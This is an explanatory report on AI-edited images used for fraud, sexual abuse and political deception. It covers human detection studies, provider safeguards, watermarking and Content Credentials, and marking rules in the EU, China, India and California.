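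The reviewers passed the file as clear in 115 of 132 judgements. They gave a reason that pointed to an actual edit in only 14 (10.6%). All 14 concerned numbers that did not match, such as an account number that differed between two parts of the same statement. The editing had introduced these errors by accident, and the researchers had knowingly left them in. Reviewers caught the edit in 9 of the 23 cases where the mismatch was within one file, 5 of the 78 where it showed only on comparing files, and none of the 31 without a mismatch. When reviewers said that a statement looked visually wrong, they were pointing at features of the genuine original.

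Three reviewers are far too few to estimate how well lenders perform, and because the packages contained no genuine files, the study can't show how often the reviewers would have raised false alarms. The fee was $25 or $30 for a job advertised as taking one to three hours, which allows at most about four minutes a file. The agents edited text in PDF files, not photographs, so the result applies only indirectly to image editors. It does suggest that a reviewer who works from the documents alone is unlikely to catch a forger who keeps the numbers consistent. A lender who checks with the bank or employer would have a much better chance.

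Faked photographs of damaged goods can be used to claim refunds. Many Chinese shopping platforms refund customers for faulty items without requiring a return, because returning a cheap or perishable product costs more than it is worth. This leaves the customer's photograph as the main evidence. *Generative AI-Enabled Refund Fraud in Chinese E-Commerce* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 29 people who had handled refund disputes for merchants or platforms. They described customers who used AI to fake defects such as mould on fresh food and cracked screens. Some platforms approve small claims automatically, so a person may never look at the photograph.

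Merchants have tried asking for video from several angles, but customers often refuse, and proving that the evidence is fake can cost more than the refund. If the goods are perishable, merchants can't examine them afterwards. These accounts come from the losing side of the disputes, and the merchants may sometimes blame AI for honest complaints. The interviews make clear why the fraud would be profitable, but they don't establish how common it is.

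Insurance Business' *AI is making fake claims easy. Australia's insurers are fighting back together* (2026) reported that Australian insurers thought their defences were lagging behind doctored photographs and invented paperwork. In Lithuania, the insurer Lietuvos draudimas said in a press release, carried in ELTA's *Draudikai* in November 2026, that some claimants enlarge real damage in photographs and others invent it. An enlarged dent is probably harder to detect than an invented one, because the car, the accident and most of the picture are genuine. Insurers have a reason to publicise such cases, since the publicity may deter other claimants.

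### How well people spot an edit

Four experiments since 2024 have tested whether people can recognise edited pictures by eye. In the largest, an online quiz run by Microsoft, players judged 15 pictures one at a time as real or AI-made. *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?* (Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues, 2025) analysed a week of the quiz's results from August 2024. *CannyEdit* (2025), a paper on an editing method of the same name, showed people a real picture next to an edited one and asked which was the edit. *Attention Capture Is Not Detection* (Deng, 2026) used a webcam to track participants' eyes while they judged photographs. *Biomedical Research Images Manipulated by Generative AI to Alter Scientific Outcomes* (Luo, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested scientists on laboratory images that OpenAI's Images 2.0 had altered to change the apparent result of an experiment.

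| Experiment | Participants | Pictures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roca and colleagues | 12,500 quiz players | Real, AI-generated and AI-edited | 62% right overall, under 50% on edited pictures |
| *CannyEdit* | 96 general users, 41 experts | Pairs, one real and one edited | General users chose the edit 49.2% of the time, experts 42.0% |
| Deng | 59 online participants | 1,704 judgements of edited photographs | 841 correct, about 49% |
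| Luo and colleagues | 24 researchers with PhDs | 52 real, 52 edited | 50.5% right on average |

The score expected from guessing depends on each study's design. It is exactly 50% for *CannyEdit*'s pairs, so general users were in effect guessing. Luo and colleagues used equal numbers of real and edited images, so guessing would also score 50%. Their reviewers called 38.5% of the edited images fake, but also 38.5% of the authentic ones. In Microsoft's quiz, about two thirds of the pictures were AI-made, so a player who always answered "AI" would have scored about 67%, which is better than the actual average. Deng's 49% covers only edited photographs, so it can't be compared with chance without knowing how often the same people called untouched photographs edited.

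Edited photographs seem harder to spot than pictures made from scratch. Players in Microsoft's game recognised 63% of all the AI pictures but fewer than half of the edited ones. Software had replaced an object in each edited photograph with a new version of the same thing, so the scene still made sense and most of the pixels were real. But *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025) found that people judging wholly generated portraits averaged 54%, and needed more than ten seconds a picture to do meaningfully better than chance.

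Deng's study helps explain the failures. Deng varied the size of each edit and whether the new object belonged in the scene. In one bedroom photograph, software replaced a dog with either a cat or a toaster. Participants looked at the edited area in 1,381 of the 1,704 trials (81%), yet gave the right answer only about half the time. An implausible object roughly doubled the odds of a correct answer, while size had a much smaller effect. People apparently notice the cat but accept it because a cat on a bedroom floor looks normal. A careful forger adds plausible objects, such as a crocodile in a tropical reservoir.

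These tests may make people look worse at spotting fakes than they are. Luo and colleagues made 5 to 10 attempts at each image on average and discarded the failures, so their results apply to successful forgeries, not typical first attempts. *CannyEdit* tested its own method, and participants recognised edits made by rival methods 76% to 89% of the time. However, the image editors of late 2026 are better than any of those tested. Participants also knew that some pictures might be fake, whereas someone scrolling through a news feed usually has no such warning.

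The experiments also removed information that people use outside a laboratory. The screenshots on the landscaper's phone, the inspection of Carlisle Bridge, the original arrest photograph and the video of the masked agent all came from outside the fake pictures. Someone who can look for another photograph of the same event has a better chance of spotting a fake than someone studying the pixels, but searching takes time, and some events have only one photograph.

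### The liar's dividend

If people can't tell real photographs from fakes, someone caught in a real photograph can call it a fake. They need only create enough doubt to avoid the consequences. The legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron named this advantage the "liar's dividend". It grows as the public learns what AI can do, so even honest warnings about fakes may add to it.

*The Liar's Dividend* (2025), by Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno, is the best-known direct test of whether politicians benefit from calling real scandals misinformation, though its experiments predate the current image editors. In five survey experiments, more than 15,000 American adults saw reports of real political scandals, followed by made-up responses from the politicians. Claiming that the story was misinformation raised support for the politician when the evidence was a written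 report, but was largely ineffective against video. The study does not settle whether the claim would work against a still photograph, and video may have become less persuasive as faked video has improved.

The spotting experiments indirectly support this. Totals from Microsoft's quiz imply that players mistook about 40% of the real photographs for AI. The three pictures that players most often got wrong were all real, and only 12.6% correctly judged a photograph of American troops in Afghanistan in which the light and frozen helicopter blades look artificial. Many people would be ready to agree with a politician who called a picture like that fake. But a quiz about fakes makes players suspicious, and calling a picture AI in a game has no consequences. Neither the quiz nor the study of scientists tested whether a denial changes anyone's mind.

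Detection software may not help an honest photographer much. PUB's tools could not establish that the crocodile picture was fake, and such tools may well be just as inconclusive about a real photograph that someone disputes. Levy Armstrong was better placed because she had her own video and a government account had already published the original.

### How often it happens

Data on the frequency of these fakes are much weaker than those on sexualised edits. Researchers could sample sexualised edits from Grok's public replies, but a faked refund photograph goes to one merchant and a faked photograph of a dent to one insurer. Companies can count only the fakes they catch, so their figures omit the successful forgeries, which matter most. The figures also rise when companies look harder, whether or not fraud has increased.

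The percentages quoted usually cover more than AI-faked evidence. Zhang and colleagues cite an industry survey in which 57% of merchants reported a rise in refund and policy abuse over the past year, and news reports saying that about half of merchants' appeals concern improper refunds. Both figures include abuse that involves no AI, such as returning worn clothes or lying about a delivery. Fact-checks of political fakes show that individual pictures were false, but not what share of the pictures people see is edited to deceive. A better estimate of faked claims would require an insurer or shopping platform to take a random sample of paid claims and check them against the physical goods.

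## The case for refusing harmful edits at the tool

Anyone who wants to make a fake nude of a classmate with a hosted editor has to send the provider the classmate's photograph and a request. The provider can refuse before any fake exists. People who favour refusal at the tool argue that this is the best moment to act, because by the time any later remedy applies, somebody already has the fake.

A sexual edit arguably does harm as soon as the editor makes it. A man who secretly films his neighbour undressing wrongs her even if he never shows anyone the film. If he makes a nude of her from a holiday photograph, he also has a sexual picture she never agreed to, and he can later post it or use it to blackmail her. The law already takes this view of child sexual abuse material. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, note that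 possessing it is a crime in most of the world, and that each viewing harms the child again. The argument is weaker for other fakes. The crocodile picture did no damage while it stayed on the landscaper's phone, and a forged bank statement harms nobody until a lender relies on it.

Taking a picture down rarely undoes the damage. The victim has to find the fake, report it and wait for an answer, and do the same for every copy on every site. Maddie, the student whose photograph strangers altered with Grok, reported the pictures to X and got no reply. When boys pass a fake around in a private chat, the victim can't report it unless someone in the chat tells her about it.

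The provider also knows more than anyone who handles the picture later. A moderator who receives only a picture of a woman in a bikini can't tell whether an AI editor added the bikini, but the provider can compare the result with the original photograph and the request. The provider still doesn't know whether the woman agreed to the edit or what the user will do with the picture.

### Before anyone uploads a photograph

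OpenAI's system cards and Google's model cards both include the training data among the safeguards. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Image* (2026) lists dataset filtering and "conditional pre-training", which usually means labelling training examples by quality or harmfulness so that developers can later steer the model away from the bad ones. The card compares the model with its rivals on ten editing benchmarks but gives no safety score, so readers can't tell how well either measure works.

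A data filter can check every picture in the collection without keeping a user waiting, and any effect it has stays in the model wherever people run it. Some campaigners want much stricter filtering. In July 2024 the National Center on Sexual Exploitation (2024), an American group that opposes pornography, urged OpenAI to remove all sexually explicit material, including adult pornography, from its training data. It argued that models trained on such material normalise sexual exploitation.

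Even removing every abusive picture from the training data would leave gaps, because a model can combine things it learned separately. A model trained on pictures of adults in swimwear and children in school uniform may still be able to sexualise a child. Most deceptive edits involve ordinary subjects, such as crocodiles, bridges and bank statements, which can't be filtered out because a general editor needs them for everyday work.

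### The request and the photograph

At OpenAI, a language model checks each request against policy before the image model runs. This works well for requests that state their purpose openly, as many requests to Grok did in January. But it is often hard to tell from the wording alone whether an edit is harmful. A request to "adjust the brightness" is harmless for a landscape, but for a photograph of abuse it produces a clearer copy.

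In *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested how four editing systems handle requests to edit pictures that are already harmful. They consider the right response debatable, because the edit may add no further harmful content, but refusing it keeps the editor from improving a picture that someone may go on to share. They think the provider should accept requests to blur a face or a wound in such a picture, because blurring reduces the harm. A filter that blocks every edit of a violent photograph would block those requests too.

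Detecting nudity is the easiest of several tasks in checking an uploaded picture, because developers have worked on nudity classifiers for over a decade. But it is of limited use against edits that undress people, because the uploaded photograph normally shows someone fully dressed.

Known abuse images are also fairly easy to detect. Hash matching reduces a picture to a short digital fingerprint and compares it with the fingerprints of images that investigators have verified. OpenAI uses fingerprints from its own child safety team and from Thorn, a child protection nonprofit. The method can't recognise an image that nobody has catalogued, so providers also need a classifier that estimates whether a new image shows abuse. Fewer than five such classifiers are on the market, according to Tech Policy Press, and outsiders can hardly test them because the material is illegal to possess.

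OpenAI released its own classifier in November 2026, free to vetted organisations. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports the company's estimate that, on pictures uploaded by users, the classifier would flag 48% fewer images than existing tools while finding about as many abusive ones. For every 100 images the existing tools flag, it would flag 52, so the share of flags that are correct would be about $100/52\approx1.9$ times as high, and human reviewers would see far fewer innocent family photographs.

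OpenAI (2026) also published a model card for the classifier that breaks down its results by the estimated age, race and sex of the people shown. According to Rodriguez and colleagues, the classifier's main signal detected about 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as showing Black people, against 84.5% to 90.3% for the other groups. Rival classifiers may be better or worse, but their makers publish no comparable figures.

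However, an ordinary school photograph is not an abuse image, so even a perfect abuse classifier would rightly let it through. To protect the pupil in it, the provider has to estimate whether she is a minor and, if so, apply stricter rules to edits of her picture. OpenAI (2025) added extra safeguards for minors when it built image generation into GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. Age estimates will be least reliable for teenagers close to 18, who are among the most likely targets in schools.

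Recognising particular people is harder still. A provider can compare faces with a list of politicians and celebrities, but a pupil or a colleague won't be on it. A system that could recognise everyone would need a database of everyone's face, which would create a serious privacy problem.

Providers can also judge the request and the photograph together. The safeguards OpenAI listed for Images 2.0 in April 2026 checked the text, the uploaded picture and the result. For Images 2.5 in September, OpenAI added a "combined analysis of input images and prompts", meant to catch malicious edits. Even a joint check doesn't help with the crocodile example, where the photograph, the request and the combination are all unremarkable.

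### The model's own refusal and the finished picture

The image model itself can also refuse a request. Google DeepMind's listed mitigations include supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on examples of good responses, and reinforcement learning from human and critic feedback, which then rewards it for better ones. Gemini's image models can refuse in words because they return text as well as pictures, whereas an older editor such as InstructPix2Pix always returned a picture.

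A model can also respond with a harmless picture, such as a clothed figure when the user wanted a nude. How often this happens seems to depend heavily on the subject. When OpenAI tested Images 2.5 with prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures, about nine in ten of the sexual prompts ended in a block, whereas about nine in ten of the political ones led to a picture that OpenAI classed as safe. An advantage of trained refusal is that the model uses the photograph and the request together. But it is a tendency, not a fixed rule, so relying on it alone would be risky for a provider.

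The output filter can catch nudity that nobody asked for, and a harmful result from a request that seemed innocent. It acts after the image is made but while the only copy is on the provider's servers, so the provider can delete it and leave the user with nothing to post. The filter is much weaker against deception, because a good forgery of a bank statement looks real, and the picture doesn't show whether the user is a fraudster or a film-maker who needs a prop.

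Many editing apps run on another company's model, and their developers can add further checks. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes a free filter that accepts text and images, scores them for each category of harm and reports whether the text or the image triggered a flag. For known abuse images, OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* points developers to hash lists and to a matching service from the Internet Watch Foundation for small businesses. A small company can therefore have a basic version of the chain without building one, though it still has to choose to use these tools.

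### Acting against the account

All the checks described so far apply to one edit at a time. A provider that keeps an account's history can also find patterns, such as a user trying the same refused edit on photos of twenty classmates.

In November 2026 OpenAI announced graduated penalties for people who use ChatGPT to look for child abuse material. Newsroom America reported that users get a warning and an offer of help, lose the conversation and can't use ChatGPT for 24 hours. Repeated violations can lead to longer suspensions, closure of the account and a report to the authorities. OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* presents the warnings partly as a way to point people towards help.

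Providers have good reason not to close accounts based on a classifier's flags alone. When the image company fal tried OpenAI's new classifier, its reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as new abuse material. At invideo AI, another early user, one flagged case in four led to a ban. Closing an account also comes too late to stop the first edit, and a banned user can open a new account or move to another service. OpenAI has joined Lantern, a programme through which companies exchange signals about child sexual exploitation. This should make it harder for offenders to move between member companies, but not to services outside the programme.

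### What the policies forbid

The whole chain enforces whatever the provider has decided to prohibit. In an appendix, Yang and colleagues compared providers' policies across 11 categories of risk and found explicit bans in all 11 for OpenAI, nine for Google and six for Alibaba. OpenAI's full score means less than it appears to, because the categories come from a 2022 OpenAI policy. The terms the researchers attribute to Alibaba come from a website named after its Qwen editor and may not be the company's own.

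None of the categories deals specifically with minors, consent or forged documents, so the table combines the findings with the wording of OpenAI's usage policies (October 2025), Google's Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy (December 2024), xAI's acceptable use policy (January 2025) and the 2025 terms for FLUX.1 Kontext [dev], a downloadable editor from Black Forest Labs. Each cell lists what the rules prohibit, unless otherwise noted.

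| Subject | OpenAI | Google | xAI | Alibaba, in Yang and colleagues | Black Forest Labs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | Using a likeness without consent in ways that could pass as authentic | Impersonation meant to deceive, and intimate imagery without consent | Pornographic depictions; on X since January 2026, edits into revealing clothing | Harassment, by implication | Unlawful, defamatory or abusive uses |
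| Minors | Sexual content | Sexual abuse and exploitation | Sexualisation and exploitation | Sexual content of any kind | Unlawful content |
| Nudity | Sexual content | Sexually explicit content | Adult content allowed, within limits | Sexual content | Unlawful content only |
| Politics | Campaigning and election interference | Deceptive claims about democratic processes | General rules only | No rule | General rules only |
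| Forged documents | Deception and illegal activity | Fraud and deception | Illegal activity | Illegal activity | Unlawful uses |

Yang and colleagues recorded no Google rule on politics because their category covers any political content, such as a picture of a protest, whereas Google prohibits only deceptive political content. Google's approach restricts satirists less, but a filter then has to judge whether a political picture is meant to mislead, which may not be clear from the photograph or the request. The rules on forged documents have the same weakness because they prohibit a purpose, while the editor receives only a picture and a written request.

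xAI's rules show how much the exact wording matters. Its policy already prohibited pornographic depictions of people when the Grok surge began, but a woman in a bikini is not obviously pornographic, so many of the edits may have broken no written rule. X closed that gap only when it named revealing clothing. Supporters of refusal can fairly point out that X was able to make this change centrally, without waiting for a single victim to complain. It could presumably have done so in August 2025, when outsiders first warned xAI about its image generator.

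In March 2025, OpenAI loosened its rule on pictures of public figures. Its earlier DALL·E models had tried to block all such pictures. With GPT-4o's image generation, OpenAI allowed pictures of adult public figures unless the person opted out, but still prohibited sexual and other harmful depictions. It made this change despite listing the new model's realism and ability to transform uploaded pictures among its risks. OpenAI said a blanket ban also blocked educational, historical, satirical and political uses. Joanne Jang, who led its work on model behaviour, added that OpenAI didn't want to decide who was important enough to deserve protection.

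These are reasonable objections to a list of protected names, and a cartoonist who wants to draw a president is better off under the new rule. However, the opt-out moves work from the company to the person in the picture, who has to know that the option exists. A politician who fears a faked arrest photograph can also prevent it only by blocking harmless pictures as well. Everybody who hasn't opted out depends on the filters to catch each harmful edit.

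### When the model runs on the user's own machine

Once someone downloads a model, the only usage policy left is the licence, which sets the conditions for using the files. Alibaba released its 2025 Qwen editors under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence with no rules about what people may make. Black Forest Labs' terms for FLUX.1 Kontext [dev] require users to run content filters or have someone review the pictures. The company supplies filter code with the model, but a person running it at home can leave that code out.

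Yang and colleagues made an unusually direct comparison by testing one Qwen editor in two forms. Alibaba's hosted version blocked about 7% of the 5,940 combinations of picture and request. The downloaded version, running on the researchers' own hardware, blocked none, even when the requests were written to be harmful. So all the refusals came from safeguards Alibaba had put around the model.

That result is for one model, and makers can build some resistance to misuse into the model files. Black Forest Labs reports that it filtered sexual material out of its training data and fine-tuned Kontext against abuse before release. Such measures make misuse harder, at least until someone trains the model further to undo them.

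Licences have more force against businesses. A company that sells edits made with an open-weight model has customers, a payment processor and usually a name, so the maker can threaten to sue or withdraw permission. An undressing site with hidden owners has less to fear, and a teenager with a gaming computer has almost nothing to fear. The maker of an open-weight model also can't correct a mistake as a hosted provider can. X changed Grok's rules for every user at once, whereas Alibaba or Black Forest Labs can publish a safer version of a model but can't recall the copies people already have.

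## The case for marking every AI-edited image

People who favour marking would allow an edit like the fake Pandan Reservoir crocodile but have the AI editor attach a signal that software can read. If the landscaper's photograph had carried a readable mark, the water agency could have found out within minutes that an AI tool had changed it. The provider also would not have to guess what a user intends, because it always knows that its own editor changed the picture.

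The best-known supporters of marking are Google, the EU and the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), the industry group behind Content Credentials. Google DeepMind's paper on its watermark, *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025), says the coalition wants to let AI companies disclose that their tools made a picture and let users verify this. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) say that marking benefits news media, researchers, platforms and search engines as well as ordinary viewers. In *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, Reinisch (2026) argues that the more photorealistic AI pictures become, the more help people need to identify them. The near-chance scores in the experiments on spotting AI pictures support that argument.

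All of this concerns deception, so a label would have done little for Julie Yukari and other victims of sexualised edits, who can suffer even when viewers know the picture is fake. The European Commission also says that a label does not affect whether a picture is illegal.

### How a watermark gets into the pixels

SynthID adds its mark after the image model has finished, so it works with any generator or editor. A neural network called the encoder takes the finished picture and returns a copy with slightly altered pixels. A second network, the decoder, can later estimate whether a picture carries the mark without needing the original.

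Developers train the two networks together. The encoder marks a picture, software alters the result at random (by cropping, compressing or brightening it, for example), and the decoder has to tell it apart from an unmarked picture. Gowal and colleagues write the goal as

$$\min_{f,g}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(g(\tau(f(x))),+1)+\ell(g(\tau(x)),-1)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad d(x,f(x))\le\epsilon$$

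Here $x$ is a picture, $f$ the encoder, $g$ the decoder and $\tau$ the random alteration. The correct answer is $+1$ for a marked picture and $-1$ for an unmarked one, and $\ell$ is the penalty for wrong answers. Training reduces the average penalty ($\mathbb{E}$) over many pictures and alterations. The condition on the right keeps the mark invisible by requiring $d$, a measure of how different the marked copy looks from the original, to stay below the limit $\epsilon$. A higher limit makes the mark easier to detect but easier to see.

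The mark can also carry a payload, a string of bits that might identify the model or the customer. The version of SynthID that Google offers to partners holds 136 bits in a picture of 512 × 512 pixels. A longer payload makes the mark either more visible or more fragile.

Google relied on people to judge whether the mark was invisible, because automatic quality scores missed obvious flaws. Team members compared original and marked copies side by side. The developers wanted them to pick out the marked copy only about half the time, as they would by guessing. Pictures with little texture, such as sparse drawings and logos in a few flat colours, were the hardest to mark. The researchers suggest leaving nearly uniform pictures unmarked. A scanned bank statement is mostly white paper and black text, so forged documents may be harder to mark well than forged news photographs.

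### Detection as a statistical test

An unmarked photograph may resemble a marked one by chance, and a simple kind of watermark shows how to calculate the risk. Suppose every marked picture carries the same 48-bit pattern, and the decoder reads 48 bits from whatever picture it receives. Compression and cropping can damage a genuine mark, so the checker accepts any picture in which at least 40 bits match. Assume that each bit of an unmarked picture matches with a probability of one half, like a coin toss. The chance of a false alarm is then

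$$P(X\ge 40)=\sum_{k=40}^{48}\binom{48}{k}\frac{1}{2^{48}}=\frac{465{,}174{,}935}{281{,}474{,}976{,}710{,}656}\approx 1.65\times 10^{-6}$$

where $X$ is the number of matching bits and $\binom{48}{k}$ counts the ways in which exactly $k$ of the 48 can match. An unmarked picture therefore passes about 1.65 times in a million, or some 165 times in 100 million pictures. Requiring 44 matches would cut the rate to less than one in a billion, but the checker would then miss any genuine mark with more than four damaged bits.

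These tiny rates matter because platforms check so many pictures. Gowal and colleagues compared watermarks at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, which is reasonable for ranking methods but would be poor for a social network. If a platform checked 100 million pictures, one million of them marked, a checker that found every mark would also flag 99,000 unmarked pictures at that rate, so 9% of its alarms would be false. At a rate of 1.65 in a million, about one alarm in 6,000 would be false.

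The coin-toss assumption makes the sum easy, but the bits that a decoder reads from real unmarked pictures usually don't behave like fair coins. Gowal and colleagues therefore prefer to measure the false-alarm rate. They run the decoder on $n$ pictures known to be unmarked and record its score for each. For a new picture, they calculate

$$p=\frac{1+\text{number of unmarked pictures scoring at least as high}}{n+1}$$

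The software reports a mark when $p$ falls below a chosen limit. The false-alarm rate should not exceed that limit, as long as the pictures people check resemble those in the collection. With $n$ unmarked pictures in the collection, $p$ can never be lower than $1/(n+1)$, so a limit of 1.65 in a million requires more than 600,000 of them. The researchers also run the opposite test, against pictures known to carry the mark, and let the software give no answer when the evidence is unclear.

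### The signed record

Content Credentials can hold far more information than a watermark. OpenAI says the record may include the tool that created the file, the date and other details of its history. It can also show which edits somebody has made, according to PetaPixel's *OpenAI Gets Serious About Detecting Fake Images* (2026).

When the shopkeeper's editor saves the picture of his sister in a red coat, it writes a record of the tool, the time and the type of edit. It adds to the record a hash, a short number calculated from the picture data that changes completely if even one pixel changes. (The fingerprints that providers use to recognise known abuse images must instead stay nearly the same when a picture changes slightly.) The editor then signs the record with the provider's secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key.

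If someone later alters the picture, its hash no longer matches the one in the record. A forger can't fix this by writing the new hash into the record, because the signature then fails. But the record is only attached to the file, so it can be removed, and a file without it looks like any ordinary picture.

Each tool that supports the standard adds its own signed record and keeps the earlier ones. A press photograph might have one record from the camera, another from an AI editing tool that removed a passer-by and a third from the newsroom that cropped it. A picture editor can then see which step used AI. The signatures show who signed each record, but they don't prove that the scene was genuine, since a camera will also sign a photograph of a staged event.

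A missing record proves nothing, because most photographs never had one and, as Gowal and colleagues note, metadata often gets lost by accident. Even where marking is common, a missing mark is only weak evidence that a picture is not an AI edit. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 pictures in a feed are AI edits and half of those still have a readable mark. Of the 950 pictures without one, 50 are AI edits, so the share falls only from 10% to about 5%. The share of deceptive edits would fall less, because a forger has a reason to choose a tool that adds no mark. OpenAI's checking tool gives no definitive answer when it finds no signal, according to maxrave.dev's *OpenAI adds SynthID watermarking and previews a public image verification tool*.

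### From the watermark back to the record

OpenAI says the two kinds of mark reinforce each other, because the record gives the context and the watermark may survive when the record is lost. The watermark can also be used to recover the record. The provider gives each picture an identifier, hides it in the watermark's payload and stores a copy of the record under that identifier. When someone finds the picture without its metadata, a decoder reads the identifier and fetches the stored record. The C2PA standard calls this link a "soft binding", and the link through the hash a "hard binding".

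Even a 48-bit payload would provide about 281 trillion identifiers, enough for more than 1,300 years of pictures at the 4 billion a week that OpenAI reports. But reading an identifier correctly is harder than detecting a mark. Forty matching bits out of 48 are enough for detection, but an identifier with one wrong bit leads to another picture's record or to nothing. If a decoder had an independent 99% chance of reading each bit in a 136-bit payload correctly, it would get all 136 right only about a quarter of the time. Developers therefore build in redundancy so that software can correct a few errors.

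A recovered record describes the picture as it was when the provider marked it. If someone has changed the picture since, the watermark may still lead to the old record, so a person has to compare the two versions. As a further check, Gowal and colleagues suggest that the provider keep a compact description of each picture and search for similar ones. This would also help against forged watermarks that make a genuine photograph look AI-made, because the photograph would have no match in the provider's collection.

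Identifiers that point to people create a privacy problem. The European Commission says providers should not process information about a picture's creator for marking or detection. A careful provider would therefore assign the identifier to the picture, not to the user's account.

### A picture that is mostly real

A watermark that only signals AI involvement is enough to answer a viewer's main question about a wholly generated picture. It doesn't show which part of an edited photograph is false, and it is the same whether the edit produced a red coat or an invented crowd at a rally.

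SynthID's encoder marks the whole finished picture, including both the sister's recoloured coat and the real shopfront behind her. A detector might then flag a cropped view of the shopfront as AI-made, although every detail in it came from a camera. A detector might also miss a small piece of a marked picture pasted into an unmarked photograph, because only a fraction of the mark comes with it. Gowal and colleagues list fractional watermarks among the problems that still need work. They tested a rival method, Meta's Watermark Anything, which can mark separate areas of a picture but has a payload of only 32 bits.

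Content Credentials deal with this better. The record can list the edits and include a small copy of the earlier version, so a viewer could compare the blue coat with the red one. This works only if the editor writes a detailed record and the record reaches the viewer.

Marking every AI edit could also harm honest photographers. Phones and editing programs now use AI for routine jobs such as reducing noise. If those photographs carried the same mark as the crocodile picture, a politician caught in a genuine one could point to the mark as evidence of fakery, which would add to the liar's dividend. If people are to take a marking rule seriously, it therefore needs a threshold below which edits go unmarked.

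### Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act

Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act, quoted by Jarovsky (2026) in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, requires providers to ensure that AI output is "marked in a machine-readable format" and detectable as AI-made or manipulated. The duty doesn't apply where a system only assists with standard editing or doesn't substantially alter the input or its meaning. The European Commission's non-binding guidelines give examples of both kinds of edit.

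| No mark required | Mark required |
|---|---|
| Removing dust spots or red-eye | Adding, removing or replacing people or objects in a way that changes the meaning |
| Minor adjustments to colour, contrast or brightness | Extreme adjustments that change the message |
| Blurring faces | Replacing a face or substantially changing it |
| Deleting or obscuring the background | Combining pictures so that people or events appear differently |
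| Turning a black-and-white picture into colour | Changing a person's body shape or skin colour |

Under this test, the size of the edit is irrelevant. A new total on a receipt may alter only a few dozen pixels, but it changes what the receipt means. Recolouring the sister's coat is a less clear case. It is probably harmless, unless a witness has described a thief in a red coat, which is information the editor doesn't have. The exemption for backgrounds is surprising because a background can determine much of what a photograph means, as when a politician is standing in front of a protest. The exemption removes the duty to mark but still allows marking, so a provider can avoid these judgements by marking every edited image, though more trivial edits would then be marked.

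The marking rule has applied to new systems since August 2, 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gave providers of systems already on the market until December 2 to comply, the day the EU's ban on undressing tools took effect. Jarovsky puts the maximum fine for failing to mark at the higher of €15 million and 3% of worldwide turnover, or the lower of the two for small and medium-sized companies. It is too early to judge how strictly regulators will enforce the rule.

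The duty covers providers outside the EU if people in the EU use the output, and it requires them to make a means of detection available. A person who uses an editor for private, non-professional purposes is not a deployer under the Act and so has no duty to label the result. Article 50(4) requires companies and public bodies that publish deepfakes to label them visibly. Platforms that merely pass on other people's pictures have no marking duty under the Act, though the European Commission strongly encourages them to preserve the marks. The social networks where most people would see an edited picture therefore don't have to tell them that it carries a hidden signal.

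### The Code of Practice

Article 50(2) does not prescribe a technology, but the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) sets out a practical way to comply. It concludes that in most cases no single technique is effective, reliable, robust and compatible with other systems all at once. Companies that sign the Code therefore commit to marking images in at least two ways, with digitally signed metadata and an invisible watermark. They may use another method, even a single one, if they can prove to regulators that it works at least as well.

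According to IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry, signatories must also prohibit their users from deliberately stripping the metadata. This gives the provider grounds to close an account but can hardly stop a determined forger. A detailed edit history is optional under the Code, and the Commission's guidelines don't require one. So marks can satisfy EU law by showing that AI changed a photograph without showing what it changed, which is what a newsroom would most like to know.

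Signing the code is voluntary, but the European Commission says companies that don't sign must show regulators by other means that their measures are adequate. Google signed but has reservations. Massin (2026), in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, warns that too many overlapping labels and legal notices could make it harder for people to get clear context. Google has a commercial interest in lighter rules, but the concern is reasonable because viewers would learn very little from a label on nearly every photograph.

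### China, India and California

China puts more weight on labels that viewers can see. Its labelling measures, in force since September 2025, require visible labels on AI-made images that could mislead the public, and identifying information in the metadata. Platforms must check for that information and tell viewers when they find it. A user can ask the provider for a file without the visible label, but the provider must then keep a log for at least six months.

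India amended its rules for online services in February 2026. Services that let people make synthetic pictures must label them prominently and, where technically feasible, embed permanent metadata with a unique identifier. Large social networks must also ask users whether their uploads are synthetic and take technical steps to check their answers. Like the EU, India exempts routine editing that doesn't materially change a picture's meaning.

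California's AI Transparency Act, which lawmakers amended in 2025 to start on August 2, 2026, covers providers with more than a million monthly users. They must embed a hidden disclosure with the provider's name, the system's version, the time and a unique identifier, which is more than the EU requires. They must also offer a free detection tool, but users can choose whether to add a visible label. Duties for large platforms begin in January 2027. The Chinese and Indian rules should give people scrolling through a feed the most immediate help, because those rules don't depend on anyone running a check.

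### Which editors mark their pictures

OpenAI marks images from its coding tool Codex and its service for outside developers in the same two ways as images from ChatGPT. Google marks all its AI-generated imagery with SynthID, and had marked more than ten billion images and video frames by October 2025. Google later put the total above 100 billion images and videos, according to maxrave.dev. Massin lists OpenAI, Apple, Nvidia, Kakao and ElevenLabs as partners in spreading the watermark. Meta has released a research demo of a tool that detects images made with Meta AI.

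On November 18, the European Commission (2026) listed 103 signatories to the Code's section for providers, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Black Forest Labs. xAI, Alibaba and Adobe were not on the list. Adobe is a founding member of the C2PA coalition, so a company's absence doesn't mean that its editors leave pictures unmarked. Signing is a larger commitment for Black Forest Labs than it looks, because people can run its downloadable models without the marking code.

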